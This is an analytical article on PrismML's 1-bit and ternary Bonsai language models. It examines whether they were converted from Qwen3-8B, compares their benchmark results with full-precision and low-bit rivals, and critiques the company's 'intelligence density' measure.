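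If "commercially viable" means that a business may legally use the model, BitNet b1.58 2B4T qualified almost a year before Bonsai, since it also has a permissive licence. Ordinary devices could also run such models before Bonsai. In *1-bit AI Infra*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced Microsoft's bitnet.cpp, free software that runs ternary models on ordinary processors. They measured speedups of 2.4 to 6.2 times on Intel-type processors and 1.4 to 5.1 times on ARM processors, the kind in phones. Two weeks before Bonsai's launch, Tether announced software for customizing BitNet models on phones and laptops. In Tether's *LoRA Fine-Tuning BitNet b1.58 LLMs on Heterogeneous Edge GPUs via QVAC Fabric* (2026), a BitNet model with 125 million weights took about ten minutes to customize on a Samsung S25.

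PrismML's launch post suggests that the company had quality in mind when it referred to commercial viability. In the post, PrismML argued that low-bit models usually lose too much ability in following instructions, reasoning and using tools "to serve as the foundation for serious products". It named no paying customers in the release, though they would be the most literal test of viability.

Bonsai has a much stronger case here. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Microsoft reported 58 percent for BitNet b1.58 2B4T, and PrismML reported 88 percent for Bonsai 8B. The gap is large, although the test conditions differed and Bonsai has four times as many weights. A fairer claim would be that Bonsai 8B was the first openly available model with binary weights throughout that came close to ordinary 8-billion-weight models on standard tests. That is an achievement, though narrower than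 the headline suggests, and it depends on how well the results hold up.

### What PrismML has disclosed

PrismML has revealed little about how it made the model beyond its use of Google's TPUs and proprietary Caltech mathematics. In the press release, PrismML wrote that it "creates models with a native 1-bit structure", and Hassibi added that the team had spent years on the mathematical theory of compressing a network without losing its ability to reason.

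PrismML promised "full technical details of our training" in a technical paper when it published its launch post, and its documentation still lists the "training approach" as one of the paper's subjects. But bopi-bot went through the paper and found no training details or description of the compression algorithm. PrismML has not announced what data it used, how many tokens the model processed or how many TPUs it needed.

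The company has published more detail about other components. Its 27-billion-weight model comes with an optional drafter, a small network that guesses several tokens ahead to speed up generation. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* page describes the drafter's number of layers, training objective and use of distillation, but has no comparable account of how the main model's weights became ternary.

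### Converted or trained from scratch

The phrases "native 1-bit structure" and "trained using Google v4 TPUs" suggest a new model trained from random weights, as BitNet was. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one reader assumed at the launch that training cost at least as much as for a full-precision model. Another thought the models were more or less quantized versions of Qwen3.

The evidence strongly suggests that PrismML converted an existing model rather than training one from scratch. Bonsai 8B shares its architecture with Qwen3-8B, though this is weak evidence because anyone can train a published design from scratch. PrismML also wrote on the model card that it would apply its method to "newer bases", which implies that it starts from an existing model. The February version of its press release described Bonsai as "quantized to 1-bit precision", a phrase that PrismML later dropped.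 bopi-bot's summary of the technical paper identifies the base as the standard Qwen3-8B. For the 27B model, PrismML states outright that it derived the weights from Qwen3.6-27B, and its announcement refers to "our compression" where the 8B announcement had "our training".

The model's behaviour is further, though weaker, evidence that it was derived from a Chinese model. In a later Hacker News thread, a user reported that a Bonsai model refused to discuss Tiananmen Square when asked directly. Such a refusal would be odd for a model that an American company had trained from scratch.

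Cost is another reason to doubt training from scratch. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so an 8.19-billion-weight model would need

6 × 8.19 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

A v4 TPU can perform up to 275 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, training from scratch would take about 4.5 million chip-hours, or half a year on a thousand chips. That would have been very difficult for a company founded in 2025 with $16.25 million in funding, even with a generous grant from Google. Further training on 100 billion tokens, as in Hugging Face's conversion of Llama 3, would take about 12,000 chip-hours, or half a day on a thousand chips.

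The statement that PrismML trained the model on TPUs is consistent with conversion, since PrismML could have started with Qwen3-8B's weights and trained them further in one-bit form. bopi-bot describes the method as post-training quantization, but that term covers anything from a few hours of calibration to a substantial training run, and the amount of training remains unknown. It seems clear that Bonsai's knowledge of language and the world came mostly from Alibaba's training, and that PrismML's contribution was to preserve it in far fewer bits.

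### Clues in the founders' research

Hassibi and his Caltech colleagues have published several papers on one-bit compression. The most recent, *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2025), studies networks in which only the last layer is trained and the hidden layers keep their random initial weights. It proves that, in the limit of very wide layers, replacing every hidden weight with plus or minus a single value does not change the expected error on new data. The one-bit version also ran almost four times faster on a laptop's graphics chip.

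This is consistent with the 36 percent loss from rounding. The rounded weights are still just as far from the originals, but the original hidden weights were random, and random signs with the right scale work equally well if the last layer learns to use them. The hidden weights of Qwen3-8B come from long training, and replacing them with random signs would destroy the model. The theorem also assumes that the last layer stays at full precision and that a network of the same kind generated the correct answers, and neither is true of Bonsai.

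Two earlier papers by the same three researchers are closer to a practical method. *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (2023) and *One-Bit Quantization and Sparsification for Multiclass Linear Classification with Strong Regularization* (2024) deal with single-layer classifiers. During training, a penalty on the largest absolute weight lowers that maximum until many weights share the same absolute value. In one experiment with five classes, 750 inputs and 500 examples, a strong penalty left nearly all the weights at plus or minus the same value, so keeping only their signs made almost no difference to the error.

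*A simple approach for quantizing neural networks* (2022), by other researchers, shows why this happens. Suppose an output depends on N weights, and the new weights must reproduce the old outputs exactly on m examples. Among the solutions whose largest weight is as small as possible, at least one has N − m or more weights at plus or minus that maximum. With 4,096 weights and 1,000 examples, at least 3,096 weights would already be binary. But a language model has to work on far more than 4,096 different tokens in context, and once m exceeds N, the result no longer guarantees any binary weights. To use the idea in Bonsai, PrismML would have to accept approximate outputs or apply the penalty to the whole network during training.

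The founders also have experience with mirror descent, a training method that could do the latter. Ordinary training subtracts the slope of the error directly from the weights. Mirror descent applies a mathematical function to the weights, subtracts the slope from the result and converts it back. When many different sets of weights would fit the training data, the choice of function determines which set the method finds, and some functions favour weights of nearly equal size. Hassibi and Sahin Lale, now a co-head of research at PrismML, analysed this effect with Navid Azizan in a 2021 paper. The straight-through procedure looks similar, since it also updates one set of numbers and converts them into another. *Mirror Descent View for Neural Network Quantization* (Ajanthan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) developed that connection into a way of training quantized networks.

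Evening out the weights before taking their signs would fit the phrase "native 1-bit structure" and Hassibi's emphasis on mathematical theory. Another possible method is error cancellation, as in Optimal Brain Surgeon. Both are inferences from the founders' publications. PrismML cited none of these papers in its press release or launch post. Caltech reportedly holds patents on the technology, but PrismML gave no patent numbers in either document.

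### What outsiders can reproduce

Outsiders could largely settle whether Bonsai was converted from Qwen3-8B by comparing the signs of the two models' weights, which are public. Two models trained from different random starting weights should agree on about half their signs. A converted model should agree with its source on far more, because *Sign Lock-In* found that signs tend to survive training. A low match would be harder to interpret, since PrismML might have rotated the matrices before rounding them.

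Because the conversion method is proprietary, nobody outside PrismML can repeat the conversion or calculate its cost. The cost matters for PrismML's business because every new base model needs another conversion.

PrismML has not disclosed its training data, which makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. If it trained the one-bit weights on text that resembles the benchmark questions, the model could keep its scores on those tests while losing more ability on other tasks. There is no evidence that PrismML did this, but ruling it out would require tests that the company did not choose.

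## How well Bonsai 8B performs

For the launch, PrismML tested Bonsai 8B and eleven other models with 6 to 9 billion weights on six benchmarks. Bonsai came fifth, with an average score of 70.5 out of 100. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, came first with 79.3, and Llama 3.1 8B came seventh with 67.1. These results are PrismML's main evidence that the model is competitive. The company's technical paper includes four more benchmarks, and two Microsoft researchers later ran other tests. In both sets of results, Bonsai fell much further behind Qwen3-8B on difficult problems than it did in the launch tests.

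### The six launch benchmarks

PrismML states on the model card that it tested every model with the same software and settings on Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics chips. It ran the models in vLLM, a server program, and used EvalScope, an open-source testing tool, to supply the questions and score the answers. According to bopi-bot's summary of the technical paper, PrismML used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, and turned thinking mode off. In thinking mode, a model like Qwen3-8B writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

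Users will see slightly different behaviour because PrismML recommends a temperature of 0.5, at which the program sometimes picks a less likely token. The same question can therefore get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Turning thinking mode off suits a phone, because long reasoning takes time and battery power, but launch scores measured that way don't show what either model can do when it reasons at length.

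Each benchmark in the table represents one skill. The labels come from *1-Bit Models Just Moved the Pareto Frontier*, a blog post about the launch by the software company Momento, and the scores come from PrismML's launch post.

| Benchmark | Skill and task | Qwen3-8B | Bonsai 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Knowledge: multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 83.0 | 65.7 | −17.3 |
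| BFCLv3 | Tool calling: choosing a function and filling in its inputs | 81.0 | 65.7 | −15.3 |
| HumanEval+ | Coding: short Python functions, which a program then runs | 82.3 | 73.8 | −8.5 |
| MuSR | Reasoning: questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 55.0 | 50.0 | −5.0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics: school word problems | 93.0 | 88.0 | −5.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions: requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit | 81.5 | 79.8 | −1.7 |
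| Average | | 79.3 | 70.5 | −8.8 |

Knowledge and tool calling account for more than 60 percent of the total loss. A tool call is a short piece of text that tells another program what to do, such as looking up the weather in Pasadena. It has to name an existing function and supply the right inputs in the right format, or the program can't run it. Qwen3-8B failed about 19 percent of the time and Bonsai about 34 percent. PrismML promotes Bonsai for agents, which carry out tasks through a series of such calls, and one bad call can stop the whole task.

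The smallest difference, 1.7 points on IFEval, may be due to chance, since it amounts to about nine of roughly 540 prompts. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, Bonsai solved 14 fewer than Qwen3-8B.

Bonsai's losses on the multiple-choice tests are larger than they look because some of the points come from guessing. Each MMLU-Redux question has four options, so guessing would score 25. Qwen3-8B scores 58 points above that and Bonsai scores 41, a loss of 30 percent. Guessing on MuSR would score about 36. Qwen3-8B scores 19 points above that and Bonsai scores 14, a loss of about a quarter. Bonsai also scores 5 points lower than Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help. It gets 12 percent of the answers wrong on that test, compared with 7 percent for Qwen3-8B.

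### Four benchmarks missing from the launch post

PrismML's *Technical references* page points to the technical paper for its evaluation methodology. According to bopi-bot, the paper covers ten benchmarks. bopi-bot's table of the results contains an error, listing Bonsai at 19.8 on GSM8K and 79.8 on IFBench, a test of unusual instructions. bopi-bot treated these numbers as correct and described a 73-point collapse in mathematics.

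The scores in the Bonsai column are shifted down one row because the first cell holds the average of all ten tests. This leaves out the last score, BFCLv3. Moving the scores back up puts GSM8K at 88.0, and it and the other launch benchmarks then match PrismML's announcement. With 65.7 restored for BFCLv3, the ten scores average exactly 59.86, the number in the first cell. Qwen3-8B's column also has an average in its first cell, in place of the MMLU-Redux score. Restoring the 83.0 from the launch post gives exactly that average, 71.02. The intelligence density that bopi-bot reports for the ten tests also fits the corrected Bonsai average.

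The corrected table gives scores for four benchmarks that PrismML left out of its launch post. The last column lists the launch benchmark that tests the most similar skill and how much Bonsai lost on it.

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen3-8B | Bonsai 8B | Difference | Similar launch benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 49.3 | 30.0 | −19.3 | MMLU-Redux (−17.3) |
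| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 84.4 | 66.0 | −18.4 | GSM8K (−5.0) |
| MBPP+ | Short Python programs | 73.5 | 59.8 | −13.7 | HumanEval+ (−8.5) |
| IFBench | Unusual instructions with checkable conditions | 27.2 | 19.8 | −7.4 | IFEval (−1.7) |
| Average of these four | | 58.6 | 43.9 | −14.7 | |
| Average of all ten | | 71.0 | 59.9 | −11.2 | |

In all four pairs, Bonsai falls less far behind Qwen3-8B on the benchmark included in the launch post. PrismML may have chosen those four because they are better known. They are also easier, which leaves a good model less room to fall behind. The choice makes compression seem to have hurt performance less than it did. Bonsai retains 89 percent of Qwen3-8B's average on the six launch benchmarks, 84 percent on all ten and 75 percent on the four that PrismML omitted.

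Bonsai's weakest result is on GPQA Diamond. It scored 30.0, which is within the margin of error of the 25 expected from guessing, since the test has only 198 questions. Qwen3-8B wasn't strong on this test either, but it scored clearly above chance.

The effect of difficulty is clearest in mathematics. Bonsai solves nearly as many GSM8K problems as its base model. These problems take a few steps of arithmetic, such as working out the price of several items with a discount. On MATH-500, which includes algebra, geometry and probability problems from competitions, Bonsai's score drops by more than three times as much. A user who tried Bonsai only on everyday arithmetic could easily miss this decline.

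### Tests by Microsoft researchers

*ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) contains the most thorough outside test of Bonsai 8B. Sukthanker and Cameron, who work in Microsoft's Applied Sciences Group, had a reason to want Bonsai to do badly, because their paper introduces a rival method for compressing models to about two bits per weight. But they ran every model through the same software and described their settings in detail.

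| Test | Thinking mode | Qwen3-8B | Bonsai 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven short-answer tests | off | 70.7 | 62.0 | −8.7 |
| MMLU | off | 73.0 | 57.8 | −15.2 |
| GSM8K | off | 87.9 | 77.8 | −10.1 |
| HumanEval | off | 63.4 | 61.0 | −2.4 |
| MATH-500 | on | 96.9 | 71.8 | −25.1 |
| AIME | on | 71.2 | 12.6 | −58.6 |

The seven short-answer tests include MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Redux, and the others cover common sense, school science, and predicting the last word of a passage. Bonsai's average drop in score is almost the same as in PrismML's launch post, and its loss of knowledge is similar too. Bonsai and Qwen3-8B both score lower on GSM8K and HumanEval than PrismML reported. The researchers gave them plain text without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, and models trained for conversation often do worse that way. On HumanEval,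 which tests coding, Bonsai came within four problems of Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, its drop was twice as large as in PrismML's test.

The last two rows are the most damaging for Bonsai. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The researchers used the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Qwen3-8B solved 71 percent and Bonsai solved 13 percent. On MATH-500, thinking mode seems to help Qwen3-8B much more than Bonsai. Qwen3-8B scored 12.5 points higher than in PrismML's test with thinking off, while Bonsai scored 5.8 points higher. These gains are approximate because the two tests also differ in other settings.

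Small errors add up over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it solves a problem of n steps with probability pⁿ. Suppose that p is 99.9 percent for the original model and 99.5 percent for the compressed one:

| Steps | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% |
| 400 | 67% | 13% |

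The two models perform similarly on short problems, but the original does much better on long ones. This is only an illustration, since real models can correct some of their mistakes, but it shows why a model can do well on GSM8K and fail at AIME.

Compressed models can also fail by never reaching an answer. Sukthanker and Cameron allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt and counted unfinished reasoning as wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of Bonsai's base model, finished 99 percent of its attempts at MATH-500. Several two-bit versions of it finished only 55 to 88 percent, often because they got stuck in loops. Bonsai 8B may have the same problem, in which case stopping it early and asking for an answer might recover some of the lost accuracy.

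Ordinary benchmarks tend to miss damage to long reasoning. When Sukthanker and Cameron removed individual stages from their compression method, Qwen3-1.7B's average on seven short-answer tests changed by less than a point, but its MATH-500 score fell from 43 to between 28 and 37. PrismML's launch benchmarks also involve fairly short answers, so Bonsai 8B's average of 70.5 is weak evidence of how well it handles long reasoning.

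The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bonsai, since PrismML tested it only with thinking mode off and may not have prepared it for anything else. A compressed model's abilities evidently depend on its training data as well as the number of bits. The researchers' own two-bit version of Qwen3-8B scored 29 percent on AIME, and 47 percent after further training that included complete chains of reasoning, with no increase in file size. PrismML could perhaps regain some of Bonsai's lost ability in the same way. However, the further training also lowered the researchers' model's HumanEval score from 53 to 47, well below Bonsai's 61.

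The smaller 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B lost more of its base model's performance than the 8B model did. In the same tests, it scored 43.9 on GSM8K, against 68.6 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 28.7 on MATH-500, against 91.2. It retained 64 percent of its base model's GSM8K score, while the 8B model retained 89 percent. Malik, Devan and Mehra also found a larger loss in the smaller model when they converted Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to ternary form. The 8B scores therefore understate the drop in quality to expect from the smallest Bonsai.

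### Why facts are hard to keep

The loss of 17 points on MMLU-Redux is consistent with research on how much knowledge language models can store. In a 2024 study, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained, then tested how much the models could recall. Well-trained models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight. Quantizing the finished models to 8 bits per weight did not reduce this capacity, but quantizing them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

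A file can't contain more information than it has bits, which sets a limit for Bonsai:

8.19 billion weights × 2 bits of knowledge = 16.4 billion bits

8.19 billion weights × 1.125 bits of storage = 9.2 billion bits

If Qwen3-8B holds as much knowledge as the biography experiments suggest it could, Bonsai has room for at most 56 percent of it, and only if Bonsai stores nothing else, such as grammar or arithmetic. It isn't clear how close Qwen3-8B comes to that limit of two bits per weight. In the experiments, each fact appeared in the training data about a thousand times, and much of the text on the internet is rarer than that. If Qwen3-8B is well below its capacity, a larger share of its knowledge could fit into Bonsai.

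General skills probably take less space to store than facts. A model can store the rule for carrying a digit once and use it in any addition, but if it loses a person's birthplace, it can't work that out from other facts. Further training on ordinary text would widen the gap between skills and facts. If PrismML trained the one-bit weights this way, grammar and simple reasoning would have come up in almost every example, while an obscure fact might never have come up. The training could then have repaired the skills and left the facts damaged.

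Scores for the ternary Qwen3-8B from Malik, Devan and Mehra also fell much more on exam questions than on questions about a given passage.

Multiple-choice tests may also understate the loss. A model that can't reliably name the capital of Australia can still pick Canberra from a list of four cities. None of PrismML's ten benchmarks measures how well a model recalls facts without answer options or a passage to read. Sukthanker and Cameron measured this for a two-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions. The two-bit version kept about half of the original model's score, compared with at least 80 percent on most tests of reading comprehension and common sense. Bonsai 8B has a larger base model and a different compression method, so its loss could be smaller, but someone who asks it factual questions on a phone relies on the same kind of recall.

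Long reasoning seems to suffer at least as much as memory in Bonsai 8B. The model lost more points on MATH-500 than on MMLU-Redux, even though MATH-500 problems require no outside knowledge except general mathematics. Its results on the launch benchmarks, however, fit Hassibi's remark that knowledge suffers sooner than reasoning or coding.

An app can make up for facts the model doesn't know by searching a set of documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt, since the model is fairly good at reading comprehension. Its weakness at long reasoning is harder to fix, and an app can only break the task into short steps or pass it to a larger model.

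### What users found

Most other outside tests were informal. A Hacker News user called nl reported trying Bonsai 8B on a personal benchmark of 25 tasks, in which a model debugs SQL database queries by calling tools. Bonsai passed 8 tasks, and the other 17 ended in bad tool calls rather than incorrect queries. Its SQL was evidently good enough whenever it managed to use the tools. The bad tool calls match its weak result on BFCLv3.

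| Model | Tasks passed, out of 25 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | 9 | over 2,000 seconds |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 8 | 200 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 976 seconds |
| Granite 7B, 4-bit | 4 | 199 seconds |

With so few tasks, scores of 7, 8 and 9 are effectively a tie. The times aren't comparable either, because nl ran Qwen3.5-4B and Nanbeige on an old GTX 1070 graphics card and used someone else's rented RTX 3090 for Bonsai. That server may also have hurt Bonsai's accuracy, because its owner had started it with the KV cache compressed to 4 bits. Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, advised keeping the cache at full precision. Errors in the cache distort the information the model stores about the conversation, including the exact format of its tools. Repeating the test with an uncompressed cache would show how many of the 17 failures came from Bonsai itself rather than from the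 compression.

Another user asked the 8B model about Harry Potter's family. It confidently answered that Sirius Black was James Potter's father, and that James was Harry's uncle and Luna Lovegood's older brother. In the books, James is Harry's father, Sirius is Harry's godfather, and Luna is not related to them. This is only one example, but a loss of factual knowledge would produce this kind of error.

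Bonsai also had trouble with web pages. One user connected it to the code editor Cursor and asked for a page that estimates pi with random numbers. The calculation was correct, but the page had no button to start it, and later changes left stray symbols in the code the user had to remove by hand. Another user asked for a timer app several times and got no working version until Google's Gemini helped with the code and the error messages. Bonsai did better on simpler requests. It wrote a decent script in the statistics language R for finding a city and showing it on a map, and it correctly formatted a famous equation by Euler.

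These reports give some idea of what to expect, but single questions are a poor way to rank models. Bonsai miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" for one user, who pointed out that Qwen3.5 0.8B, a model of similar file size, had answered correctly. A second user tried the same question on Qwen3.5 0.8B, and it failed. A few of the worst reports did not reflect the 8B model's abilities. A comment that Bonsai "hallucinates like crazy" was about the 1.7B version. Another user got strings of meaningless words from the 8B model and traced them to a bug in PrismML's version of llama.cpp, which turned a decimal number into zero. The model worked normally after a fix.

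Even so, experienced users of local models were often enthusiastic. Tim, the founder of AnythingLLM, an app for working with language models on a personal computer, tried the Bonsai models the day after the launch. In *The Bonsai 1-bit models are very good*, he called a 14-fold reduction in size a potential "game changer" for local models. His opinion is somewhat informative because he builds software for using such models, but an endorsement can't measure how much accuracy was lost in compression.

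### What "competitive" means

PrismML used the word to describe how Bonsai compares with models that have roughly the same number of weights. The launch post gives these averages and the scores for each benchmark. The table includes the two skills that declined most.

| Model | Average of six | MMLU-Redux | BFCLv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| RNJ 8B | 73.1 | 75.5 | 61.1 |
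| Ministral 3 8B | 71.0 | 68.9 | 75.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 70.9 | 72.0 | 38.4 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 70.5 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| LFM2 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 72.9 | 51.5 |
| GLM 4 9B | 65.7 | 81.9 | 21.9 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 65.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Trinity Nano 6B | 61.2 | 66.8 | 62.5 |
| Marin 8B | 56.6 | 64.8 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 7B | 55.0 | 62.5 | 15.4 |

The averages in the launch post match the individual scores, apart from a difference of 0.1 for Marin. The model card has the same scores for Bonsai and the same averages for nearly all its rivals, but several of the rivals' individual scores differ. For Olmo 3, the card gives 37.1 on IFEval, while the launch post gives 87.1. Only the higher score produces the average of 70.9. For Qwen3-8B, the card has 84.2 instead of 81.5, which would raise the average to almost 79.8. Some of the errors look like copying mistakes.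 In the card's Ministral row, the launch post's scores for instruction following and tool calling appear one column too far to the left. Recalculating the averages from the card's scores would put Bonsai fourth, but the launch post is more reliable.

Bonsai would still have ranked between third and fifth if PrismML had left out any one of the six benchmarks. The exact rank means little, though, because the models in third to sixth place are only 1.4 points apart. A single problem on HumanEval+ is worth 0.6 points, and chance could easily change the order.

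Momento emphasized that Bonsai comes within half a point of models 14 times its size. Ministral 3 and Olmo 3 fit that description, but Olmo 3's average is lowered by its score of only 38.4 on tool calling. Without that benchmark, Olmo 3 would average 77.4, six points more than Bonsai, and GLM 4 would also overtake Bonsai. Several full-precision models are clearly better for answering exam questions or writing code when no tools are involved. Bonsai ranks tenth of the twelve models on knowledge.

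PrismML's most favourable comparison with a famous model is with Llama 3.1 8B. Bonsai leads by 14 points in tool calling and 10 in coding, is slightly ahead in mathematics and following instructions, and trails by 7 in knowledge. However, Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and much of Bonsai's advantage comes from starting with a better model, Qwen3-8B, which beats Llama 3.1 8B by 12.2 points on average. Bonsai keeps 3.4 points of that lead after compression.

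PrismML's table also lacks newer models. Alibaba had already released models from its Qwen3.5 family, and Hacker News users were comparing Bonsai with them on launch day. Bonsai would probably have ranked lower in a table with the latest models of its size, although PrismML could also have compressed one of those instead of Qwen3-8B.

Bonsai 8B is competitive with a typical full-precision model of its class on short tasks. Its average score is almost four points above the mean of the other eleven models, although its weights take up only 1.15 GB. The press release overstated its performance by comparing it with the leading models. Qwen3-8B scores higher on all six launch benchmarks, and much higher on competition mathematics. Bonsai is a reasonable choice for summarizing a document, sorting messages or writing a short function, but a poor one for looking up facts without a source or for work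 that depends on a long series of correct steps.

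## Intelligence density and comparisons at equal size

On benchmark scores alone, Bonsai 8B came fifth of twelve in PrismML's tests, so the company's case for the model depends on its size. To combine quality and size in one number, PrismML introduced a measure called intelligence density in the launch post. It is the negative logarithm of a model's average error rate, divided by the model's size in gigabytes:

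intelligence density = −ln(1 − average score/100) / size in GB

Bonsai 8B's average of 70.5 means an error rate of 0.295, and Qwen3-8B's average of 79.3 means 0.207:

Bonsai 8B: −ln(0.295) / 1.15 = 1.22 / 1.15 = 1.06 per GB

Qwen3-8B: −ln(0.207) / 16.38 = 1.58 / 16.38 = 0.096 per GB

PrismML rounds the second result to 0.10 and puts Bonsai's advantage at 10.6 times. Without the rounding it is 11.0.

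PrismML says it uses the logarithm because gains are harder to achieve near the top of the scale. An improvement from 90 to 95 points halves the errors and adds 0.69 to the numerator, while one from 50 to 55 adds only 0.11. This makes sense for a model that works in many steps, since halving the error rate doubles the average number of steps between mistakes. The logarithm also slightly reduces Bonsai's advantage, which PrismML acknowledges would have been 12.7 times if the raw scores were divided by size.

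### Size matters more than quality

Among the twelve models in the launch table, the numerator of intelligence density varies by a factor of about two, from 0.80 for the weakest model to 1.58 for Qwen3-8B, while model size varies by a factor of about sixteen, from 1.15 to 18.8 GB. To match Bonsai's density, a 16.38 GB model would have to get no more than about one question in 35 million wrong.

A 1.15 GB model would need an average score of 10.5 to match Qwen3-8B's density. A program that guessed on the two multiple-choice benchmarks and scored zero on the other four would average about 10. If that program were one kilobyte, its density would be more than 100,000 per GB.

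The measure also ranks PrismML's own models in reverse order of ability. *bonsai 1bit 8b*, bopi-bot's summary of the technical paper, gives a density of 1.43 for Bonsai 4B and 2.17 for Bonsai 1.7B. At 0.24 GB, Bonsai 1.7B's density corresponds to an average score of only about 41. Full-precision models, which are not compressed, show the same pattern. Qwen3-0.6B has a density of 0.48, almost five times that of Qwen3-8B.

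When density is calculated, a small enough file can outweigh even a very large loss of ability. Bonsai 8B solved 13 percent of the problems on AIME and Qwen3-8B solved 71 percent, but Bonsai's density on that test is still one and a half times as high.

Averaging the error rates assumes that unrelated benchmarks measure a single quantity called intelligence. In the launch table, GLM 4 9B averages 65.7 and Hermes 3 8B averages 65.4, so they count as almost equally intelligent. But few users would consider them interchangeable, because GLM leads by 14 points on exam questions and trails by 48 in tool calling.

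When models differ in size, intelligence density mostly gives the smaller ones an advantage. It can help in choosing between models of about the same size, but the scores alone would do nearly as well.

### A different logarithm for the 27B model

In July 2026, PrismML announced that its 1-bit 27-billion-weight model had a density of 0.53 per GB. The announcement gives an average score of 76.1 and a size of 3.9 GB. With the natural logarithm, the result would be

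−ln(0.239) / 3.9 = 1.43 / 3.9 = 0.37 per GB

A base-2 logarithm, which counts how many times the error rate has halved, gives the published figure:

−log₂(0.239) / 3.9 = 2.06 / 3.9 = 0.53 per GB

Rounding can't explain the difference. To reach 0.53 with the natural logarithm, the 3.9 GB model would need an average of 87, which is higher than the 85.0 of its full-precision base model.

| Model | Average score | Size | Density, natural logarithm | Density, base 2 |
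|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 70.5 | 1.15 GB | **1.06** | 1.53 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 76.1 | 3.9 GB | 0.37 | **0.53** |
| Qwen3.6-27B, full precision | 85.0 | 54 GB | 0.035 | 0.051 |

The figures in bold are the ones PrismML published. In its July announcement, PrismML describes the density as "the measure we introduced with 1-bit Bonsai 8B" and does not mention a change of base. Base 2 makes every value 44 percent higher, so the 27B model appears from the published figures to have half the density of the 8B model, when it has about a third. PrismML also tested the models differently, using 15 benchmarks with thinking mode on for the 27B model and six with it off for the 8B model.

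Changing the logarithm's base multiplies every density by the same number, so ratios within the July announcement stay the same. The 1-bit 27B model still has more than ten times the density of its base model.

A model's density also depends on which size figure is used. PrismML lists the ternary 27B model at 5.9 GB, but its download page, *Ternary Bonsai 27B*, gives a deployed size of about 7.2 GB. Using the larger figure would lower the model's density by 18 percent.

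### The missing low-bit builds

The launch table compares Bonsai only with 16-bit models. On launch day, Hacker News user fxwin objected that comparing it with quantized models of similar size would have been more meaningful, and found it suspicious that PrismML had left out a quantized Qwen3. When PrismML later released its Ternary Bonsai models, other Hacker News users repeated the complaint. One called the comparisons "a bit disingenuous", and another expected Bonsai to win a fairer comparison "by a much smaller size margin".

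People may want a comparison at equal file size either to find the best model that fits in limited memory, whatever its origin, or to shrink Qwen3-8B, which they already rely on, with the least loss of quality. PrismML's launch table doesn't help with either, since it compares models with similar numbers of weights but very different file sizes.

Smaller versions of the rival models were easy to make. PrismML used a size of 16.06 GB for Llama 3.1 8B. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), published two months before the launch, reports that converting this model to a common 4-bit format took 42 seconds and reduced it to 4.9 GB, while a 3-bit version took 27 seconds and came to 3.7 GB. If the 4-bit version scored as well as the original, Llama's density would rise from 0.07 to 0.23.

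Low-bit builds lose some ability, and Qwen3 is fairly sensitive to compression. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied five established methods to Qwen3 models. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 74.7 to 69.3. If the embeddings and output head stay at 16 bits, as they usually do with these methods, the 4-bit model takes up about 6 GB, and its density on this test rises from 0.08 at full precision to 0.20.

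The losses were much larger below 4 bits. The MMLU score for the version of Qwen3-8B without conversation training fell from 76.7 to 57.7 at 3 bits. At 2 bits, the model scored about 25 with all three methods tested, the same as guessing. These results are for the simplest setup, which uses one scale for each row of weights. Llama 3 lost less at 3 bits, and Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen3's thorough training left it with fewer redundant weights.

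More recent builds do better. The table below gives results from Sukthanker and Cameron, who ran the Bonsai models and several builds of Qwen3-8B through the same tests. The Q3_K_M, Q2_K and IQ2_XXS files come from Unsloth, a company that publishes low-bit builds, and ThinkBit is the researchers' own method. Both density columns use the natural logarithm.

| Build of Qwen3-8B | Size | Average of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval | Density | MATH-500, thinking on | Density |
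|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16.4 GB | 74.8 | 0.08 | 96.9 | 0.21 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.12 GB | 72.8 | 0.32 | 95.8 | 0.77 |
| Q2_K | 3.28 GB | 69.0 | 0.36 | 91.1 | 0.74 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.61 GB | 43.7 | 0.22 | 35.2 | 0.17 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 69.8 | 0.55 | 83.7 | 0.83 |
| ThinkBit | 2.08 GB | 65.4 | 0.51 | 92.2 | 1.23 |
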